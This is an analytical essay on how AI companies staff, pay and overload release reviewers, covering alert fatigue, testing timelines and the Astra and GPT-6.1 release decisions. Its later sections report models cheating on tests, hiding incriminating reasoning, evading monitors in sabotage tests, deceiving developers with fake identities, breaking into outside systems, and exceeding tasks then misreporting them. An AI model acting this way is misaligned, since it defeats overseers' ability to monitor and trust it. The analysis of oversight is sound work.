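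In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a new head of preparedness (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). The chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". Candela had given up the job nine months earlier, so an ordinary handover was impossible. OpenAI chose Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Someone who has worked at a competitor will know a lot about how tests go wrong, but will still have to learn which exceptions OpenAI has made.

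Several other senior people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Agarwal left the same month. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) also lists among the departures Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission, and Chloé Bakalar, who had been its head of ethics for less than a year.

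David Robinson followed in October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years, he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). That is partly because OpenAI has hired so fast, but few of his colleagues can have worked there when GPT-4 launched.

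### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

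The two accounts agree on much of what changed, including that separate leaders handle separate risks. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether the result is still a team. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the reorganisation as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One Financial Times source described growing anxiety among staff that the company wasn't paying enough attention.

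What matters for a release is whether anyone still checks the separate assessments and puts them together. Let B, C and R be mistakes in assessing biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, and let H be the head of preparedness's failure to catch them. Leaving aside the chief executive's decision, a dangerous model would have got past the old team if:

T = H · (B + C + R)

If Jain checks the three leaders' work as carefully as a head of preparedness would, the expression for the new arrangement stays the same, with Jain's mistake in place of H. But a head of safety has many other duties. If Jain has to accept the three assessments largely on trust, the expression becomes T = B + C + R, and each leader is a single point of failure.

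Some dangers also cross subject boundaries. Larch might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, but able to combine them by stealing unpublished research from a laboratory. A specialist in each subject could reasonably pass it. In a job advertisement from before the change, OpenAI described the Preparedness team's work as measurement, mitigation and coordination. Specialists can measure and mitigate dangers within their own subjects, but coordination is much harder to divide among them.

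The new arrangement has an advantage when someone leaves, because losing the cyber leader doesn't take away the biology leader's knowledge, whereas a single departure could leave the old team with no overall leader. Vacancies will be more common, though. If each of three leaders has a 30% chance of leaving in a year, there is a 66% chance that at least one will leave. On balance, the change probably adds single points of failure unless Jain has a deputy or a small staff whose main job is to check the assessments against one another. OpenAI's reply to Constantin didn't mention either.

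### Safety posts at other companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has been a much more stable post. The company promised to create it in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The website AI Productivity reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over. Both still worked at Anthropic in October 2026, so anyone with a question about an old decision could ask the person who made it.

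But McCandlish was also chief technology officer, and Kaplan was chief science officer. An RSO with such a job approves models they helped develop, whereas SUBSAFE separates development from approval. Others have left despite the stability at the top. Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions.

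Google DeepMind has relied on long-serving leaders too. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company in 2010, was leading its council on the safety of artificial general intelligence in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, who had run one of the company's safety research teams, left for the British government's AI safety institute. His move took some expertise from the company to a body that tests models from several developers. Google DeepMind has no well-known office like the RSO, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a departure leaves a release without its reviewer.

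CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left, including the head of product safety. The next month Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that safety was everyone's job there, not the job of a separate department. All engineers should care about safety, but sharing responsibility this widely invites the problem of many hands, where it is hard to hold any one person responsible. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, which is a better approach.

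### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Reviewers can also stay for years and gradually lose their independence. The best-documented warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, where some of the people checking the aircraft for the US government were Boeing employees.

Two of these airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

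US law has long allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to authorise private individuals to test and approve designs on its behalf. For decades, the FAA itself chose engineers at manufacturers, and they dealt directly with its staff. A 2005 rule allowed a manufacturer to run its own certification unit and choose the people in it. Boeing began doing so in 2009. About 1,500 of its employees eventually had this authority, while the FAA office supervising them had fewer than 50 people.

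In a November 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The second figure is arguably worse, since a regulator can't deal with pressure that nobody reports. The survey doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision, and most respondents hadn't noticed any.

The US House transportation committee, which later published the survey, found a clearer failure. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

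Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. In 2019, an international group of aviation regulators found signs of undue pressure in Boeing's unit and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The House committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient" oversight. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was basically sound. Officials can follow a weak procedure correctly, so these conclusions are compatible.

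The 737 MAX needed certification from the FAA, an outside regulator that could have refused it, but much of the judgement behind that certification came from people whose careers depended on Boeing. An AI regulator that delegated its checks to the developers' own staff would have the same weakness.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer picks for its certification unit and assign them advisers within the agency. Members of the unit can speak to the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work risks a fine. Manufacturers must disclose more about critical systems like MCAS. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind new design features before it delegates decisions about them.

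These changes reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the new law reported that Boeing had limited managers' opportunities to retaliate against its certification staff, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions.

### Who appoints and pays AI reviewers?

The 2020 aircraft certification law suggests some tests of whether an AI company's reviewers are independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group, as Boeing once chose its own certifiers. Anthropic doesn't publish who appoints its Responsible Scaling Officer or sets their pay. Neither company needs an outsider to approve its choice, whereas the FAA now approves Boeing's.

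Shares give reviewers a more direct interest in a launch. Papers that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for a stock-market listing show how much its founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated that Kaplan's holding was worth about $14.3 billion and McCandlish's about $13.7 billion at the price investors had paid that spring. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost an RSO with Kaplan's shares about $143 million on paper.

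Neither man would necessarily approve a dangerous model for money. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and someone that rich has little to fear from losing a salary. A disaster would also hurt the share price. But the shares can't fall below zero, however many people a model harms, while every successful launch can raise them. An ordinary employee may be under more pressure than a founder, because the shares may be most of what they own. Calcalist reported that OpenAI was also considering a listing, possibly at a value of about $1 trillion. The advertised package for its head of preparedness included shares. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the SAG's members own, and its 2025 framework didn't name them.

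A company can also use shares to influence people after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy.

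The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is more financially independent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. But the founders will control 50.1% of shareholders' general votes after the listing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

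Outside evaluators avoid most of these interests, but they rely on companies for access. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules exclude reviewers who own shares in the company, but not those who hope to work there. People often move between AI companies and the groups that assess them, so an evaluator may be judging a future employer.

### Can insiders stay independent?

Defenders of internal review argue that insiders know the most. Boeing's own engineers understood MCAS better than the FAA did, and the problem was that they withheld that knowledge from the agency. Robinson had worked on many launches, which enabled him to criticise OpenAI's habit of fixing problems as they appeared. He thought this habit "guarantees periodic failures".

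A shared mission can also make people more willing to object. Someone who joined a company to make AI safe may care more about safety than the share price. Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to give up his shares. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in 2024 and publicly said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

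These are impressive examples of dissent, but each of these people left. A resignation can warn the public, and sometimes leads to a competitor with better rules, but it also removes an objector from the next release decision. If sceptics leave faster than their colleagues and aren't replaced by other sceptics, the group becomes more favourable to launches even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose four of ten reviewers doubt the company's safety claims, and each year half the sceptics leave but only a tenth of the others do. Without new sceptics, their share of the group falls from 40% to 27% after one year and 17% after two.

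OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but when it dismisses safety staff, their colleagues may wonder what they can safely say. Those colleagues could more easily believe that a dismissal was justified if someone outside the chain of command had confirmed it.

### Keeping reviewers and keeping them independent

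Companies could use several remedies, but some conflict with each other. Long service, for example, preserves institutional memory but gives a reviewer more time to form loyalties.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | A reviewer can object without losing the post next month | A bad reviewer stays longer; a short, renewable term encourages obedience |
| Named deputies | An illness or resignation doesn't leave the post empty | A deputy who hasn't followed the work can only sign |
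| Separate pay | Objecting to a launch costs the reviewer less | It may be hard to recruit people without offering shares |
| Removal only by the board | The chief executive can't replace a stubborn reviewer | Directors may defer to the chief executive |
| Written handovers | Past exceptions and known faults in the tests survive a departure | People may leave out anything embarrassing |

The length of a fixed term and the rules on renewal matter most. The admiral who runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation serves for eight years, which is long enough to outlast the managers who want a particular exception. The lead partner on a US public company's audit must step down after five years, because the greater worry there is that the auditor will become too friendly with the client. AI changes so fast that eight years would be very long, so a single three-year term might suit a safety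 officer. The SAG's one-year terms are too short to build up much institutional memory, and they do little to make members independent because leadership decides on reappointment.

European banking law combines two of the other remedies. Under a 2013 directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management, and it can't tie risk staff's pay to the performance of the business they check. An AI company could adopt both rules voluntarily. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the president sit on the board, and the president chairs it, so only non-executive directors should vote on removing an RSO.

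Separate pay is hardest to arrange just before a company goes public, when employees may hold many shares they can't easily sell. After the listing, the company could more easily require reviewers to sell their shares over a fixed period and pay them in cash that doesn't depend on launches. This might put off some good candidates, but people who would take the job only for the shares may not be the best people to hold a veto.

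Deputies need to attend the meetings and read the files all year. A reviewer and their deputy shouldn't be on holiday at the same time. Ideally, they also shouldn't have the same boss, because a reorganisation could remove both at once.

A handover file would be the easiest remedy. It should list every exception the company has granted, who granted it, what the company promised in return and whether it kept the promise. It should also describe the tests that have given misleading results. Current staff might use the file as much as new ones. One former OpenAI employee said that, even while working there, they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. The departing reviewer should also meet the board without the chief executive present, because people are sometimes franker in conversation than in a document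 that a court might later read.

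## Can a small team keep up with the warnings?

Reviewers can keep their jobs, independence and veto and still let a dangerous model through because they have stopped reading the warnings closely. The usual cause is alert fatigue, which can set in even when the warnings come from a good monitor. This could happen to a chief executive, an internal safety officer or a regulator, so it matters whoever signs off.

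### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose an automated monitor checks 10,000 records of what the model Larch did during testing, and 1 in 100 contains something serious. The monitor catches 90% of the serious records and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 serious records and 495 harmless ones, so about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

A reviewer who works through these flags over a year sees about 11 a week, and fewer than two of them matter. The chance that ten flags in a row are all harmless is 19%. Dismissing a flag after a glance saves time and usually does no harm, and when the flag is real, the reviewer may not find out for months. If they read only half the flags properly, they catch 45 of the 100 serious records instead of 90.

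A less sensitive monitor could therefore help the reviewer catch more serious records. Suppose the testers adjust it so that it catches 80% of serious records but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It then raises 179 flags, and 45% of them are real. If that keeps the reviewer reading every flag, they catch 80 serious records.

These invented figures aren't especially pessimistic. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit.

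### How doctors treat drug alerts

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from software that warns doctors about a prescription, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug. Doctors override an alert when they prescribe the drug anyway. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Only nine of the papers gave figures, and most of those came from teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

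Newer studies give a similar range. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. One combination of blood thinners set off about half of those alerts.

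Many alerts are wrong or unhelpful, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. At that hospital, pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the hospital and the kind of alert. The experts mostly approved when doctors overrode allergy warnings, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. They were much less likely to approve some overrides of warnings about older patients and kidney disease.

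A high share of correct overrides doesn't prove that doctors are paying attention. Someone who dismissed all 585 of the monitor's flags without opening them would be right 85% of the time but miss every real problem. How often doctors override correct warnings is more revealing. In one New York study described by van der Sijs, doctors overrode 48% of the correct warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems. In a 2025 survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them.

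### Does attention fade, or is there just too much to read?

The evidence is mixed on whether alert fatigue is a gradual loss of interest. One hospital's override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies rose from about half to about three-quarters over five years. In another study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found no such decline for six new reminders at a group of New York clinics.

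In a study of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that forty warnings in one file may be worse for a reviewer than four warnings in each of ten files.

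Hospitals have tried cutting the number of alerts. In a trial with 9,887 patients, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk there. Doctors then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Only five of the units had used drug-combination alerts before, though, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all. In the 2025 study of doctors' attitudes, the researchers removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month and saw no significant change in prescribing, so those alerts had probably done very little.

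Other hospitals sort alerts by severity. In one comparison, doctors whose software did this complied with all of the most severe alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009) attributes this to the software not letting doctors continue past them. Those alerts also made up only 0.2% of the total.

### Approving commands in Claude Code

No known study measures alert fatigue among people who approve AI releases. The closest measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command on their computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports 93%. As with drug alerts, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are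 probably safe.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that provides much more evidence about attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

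An AI classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding these tired reviewers to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automatic system the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so their own files were not at risk. But a fall from 17% to 5% within one session is hard to explain unless repetition made people less careful.

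Reviewers make release decisions a few times a year rather than dozens of times a day, they know they are looking for danger, and their names go on the result. A release decision is more like approving one of Claude Code's plans, the longer proposals it can show users before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those plans. Many probably just want something done differently, but they do seem to have read the plan.

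A release decision depends on many smaller ones that resemble permission requests. Someone has to decide that a flagged record is harmless, that a failed test was a software fault, or that a missing result can wait. If the people making these decisions approve them without checking, the reviewers may read the final report carefully and still never learn what is missing from it.

The same risk applies to people who watch a model in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work. If such a system checked 100,000 harmless sessions a day and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, staff would get a false alert about every 14 minutes.

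### How much does a release reviewer have to read?

Outsiders can't see the files that release reviewers receive, but companies publish system cards, which are long reports on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic made three major releases in 12 weeks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The company had also released at least four other models since early February.

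OpenAI was at least as busy in September. It released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. It then added two appendices to Astra's system card, one on the 22nd for two more models and one on the 29th for a set of always-on agents. It also revised the card's account of its alignment tests and corrected some medical test scores that had come from a misconfigured evaluation.

The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long. At three minutes a page, someone could read it in 16 hours, or two working days. A new card comes out about every six weeks, so a full-time reviewer could easily keep up, and even a chief executive could if they treated the reading as an important part of the job.

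Some regular readers of the cards already skip parts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says the reader eventually has to "say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the cards were so frequent by September that it concentrated on what had changed. This is a sensible way to save time, but a mistake in an unchanged passage could carry over from one model to the next. These reviewers had no power over the releases, and people who do have it may read more carefully.

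Checking the evidence takes far longer than reading a summary of it. OpenAI compared Astra's behaviour with that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 900 hours, or 22 working weeks. So everyone who approves the release has to rely on a program or a small sample to find the cases that matter.

### Days for testing

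Reviewers may also get the evidence late. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to a summary of it, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one called the change "reckless".

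Testing time has varied a lot since then. The figures below are for outside testers and come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI help and partly checked by hand. The list includes only models with a published testing time, so it may not be typical.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
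| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. None of the five reached that, though a company's own testers may have had much longer than the outside testers.

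A short testing period can leave a gap that a busy reviewer easily overlooks. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Someone skimming the file for bad results would have found none from Apollo, and could have mistaken the missing assessment for a finding that the model was safe.

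There may also be no time to check a repair. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The approvers had to rely on OpenAI's own tests of the repair.

### When the number of warnings falls

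Fewer warnings would ease a reviewer's workload but wouldn't necessarily mean that a model was safer. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had examined in the same way. Still, METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

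In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. A reviewer can't tell from the number of flags how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from weaker detection, especially if the model suspects it is being tested.

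### Rules that block a release automatically

A company could avoid relying on a tired reader by setting limits in advance and having software block any model that exceeds them. Blocking a model would then not depend on someone staying attentive or winning an argument the night before a launch.

A hospital trial in Philadelphia tested something similar with 1,981 clinicians. Some received an alert that was very hard to get past when they prescribed the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. They dropped the second drug 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the group without the new alert. But the hospital's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed. According to Penn Medicine, none of them was harmed.

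Automatic rules shift the weak point to the people who write the rules and score the tests. METR's work on Sol shows how much a scoring choice can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR followed its usual practice of counting cheating as failure. It was 71 hours when METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes.

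If a company had promised to block any model above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual method and failed under the other two. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other evidence, which an automatic rule couldn't have taken into account, to conclude that Sol wasn't close to fully automating AI research.

The company would also need someone who could make an exception, as the Philadelphia trial shows. If exceptions were easy to get, staff would soon click past the block out of habit. It would be safer if only the board could grant them, in writing, and if a missing or unreliable result counted as a failure. OpenAI already runs a blocking evaluation before staff can use its strongest models, though the value of any such block depends on what the test can detect.

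### AI systems that sort the evidence

AI could read all 54,000 records and pass on only the worrying ones. The results from Claude Code suggest this would work much better than asking a person to read them all.

Anthropic's classifier uses a fast filter to look for anything suspicious, then a slower check to examine what the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, adding the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If 100 of Larch's 10,000 records were serious and these rates held, the filter alone would flag about 935 records, 10% of them serious. With the slower check added, the system would flag about 123 records, 68% of them serious, but it would miss ten more of the serious records.

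Whether that exchange is good depends on how many of the 935 flags the reviewer would read carefully. Someone who read them all would catch more dangerous actions without the second stage, but someone who read fewer than nine in ten would catch fewer. These rates are rough, since Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions. The company also warns that the system isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

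The system that sorts the warnings becomes the weak point, because reviewers won't see the problems it misses. It may share blind spots with the model under review, particularly if the same company trained both. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Reading a random sample of the discarded records helps only if the sorter discards many serious ones. If ten of 10,000 discarded records are serious, a reviewer who reads 100 has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Testers would learn more by planting serious records and counting how many the sorter passes on.

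Summaries written by people can also leave out caveats. Alongside the full system card, OpenAI published a short version with seven main points, *Safety overview* (2026). *Safety overview* reports that Astra has become harder to monitor, but its paragraph on alignment omits the updated card's caveat that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show. A reviewer with ten minutes would probably read the short version.

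### Fewer releases or more staff

If a company released half as many models, its reviewers would have twice as long for each. They could check repairs and wait for outside testers to finish before a launch. But each new model would differ more from the last, so its file would probably contain more warnings, and Ancker's study suggests people do worst with crowded files. More money would also depend on each approval, which would put more pressure on whoever gives it. And models might spend longer in internal use before their public release, so the earlier gate would matter more.

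Hiring more reviewers would let people take turns, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment did best while they were fresh. A larger team could also look at more of the original records. But if ten specialists each send five pages of warnings to a single decision-maker, such as the chief executive, that person receives 50 pages, and whoever shortens them to two has a great deal of influence over the release.

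A company could let each specialist block a release within their own subject, so that an urgent warning about biology didn't have to share space with nine others. The chief executive would then have much less to read. Each subject would still need at least two specialists, so that no subject depended on one person's attention.

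## What stopped, delayed and contested releases show

Busy reviewers do sometimes stop a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training in 2026, and there are older cases at Google, Meta and Microsoft. These cases are the best public evidence of how release gates work in practice, though companies seldom say who objected or who decided.

### Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra twice in the summer of 2026. In July, after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Jobs resumed only after OpenAI had checked each one. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, which halted some of Astra's training.

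The August slowdown began after internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra's programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

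By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a browser's protected environment and run commands on the computer running it. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. But the company judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

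Astra's safeguards were substantial. In tests that used jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also added what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees can use it. The launch summary doesn't give the pass mark or name anyone who can grant an exception.

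OpenAI also changed its default response to suspicious behaviour in research. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. But a month later OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving training run, so a rule to pause work also requires a reliable way to stop it.

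### Who decided on Astra?

OpenAI attributes the August warning to its own tests and to "expert assessments", but doesn't say who the experts were or whether they worked for the company. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't name the person who approved the pause, the restart or the release. They also don't mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board.

OpenAI may well have followed the procedure in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, chief executive Sam Altman publicly defended the slowdown, which suggests he was closely involved. But outsiders don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended the release, whether anyone wanted a longer delay, or whether the board saw the evidence before 3 September.

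The company was also rewriting the framework at the time, and had earlier left open which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. Whoever approved Astra's safeguards was therefore partly setting the standard and partly judging whether the model met it.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a favourable answer, because the ability that made Astra dangerous also made it valuable to customers who buy models to defend against cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards these sales as a critical source of revenue.

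Later evidence made the release more debatable. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested Astra on very hard hacking exercises in which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

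The two sets of tests differed, so both results could be correct. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in the institute's simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute's findings show that a second team with different tests can reach a much less reassuring result, in this case 25 days after the launch, but they don't prove that OpenAI should have held Astra back.

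### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

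Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the company scrapped the launch because GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two kinds of test, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions makes its mistakes harder to find.

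After the GPT-4o flattery episode in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch. This time the testers also had scores to support their concern. GPT-6 Astra was a clear standard to compare against, because it is hard to justify replacing a model with a less honest one.

OpenAI also had a current model to offer customers, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks when the company shelved Astra's successor. Still, Jackson notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

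Jain may have raised the concern, made the decision or only explained it to reporters. Jackson attributes the decision only to OpenAI and doesn't mention the SAG or the board. OpenAI hasn't made clear how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether it had set the bar before seeing the scores.

It is also unclear how widely employees had used GPT-6.1 by then. OpenAI had said earlier in September that models like Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. If GPT-6.1 had passed that evaluation, the requirements for internal use were less demanding than those for release; otherwise, the evaluation may have prevented internal use as intended. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, but that doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 had passed.

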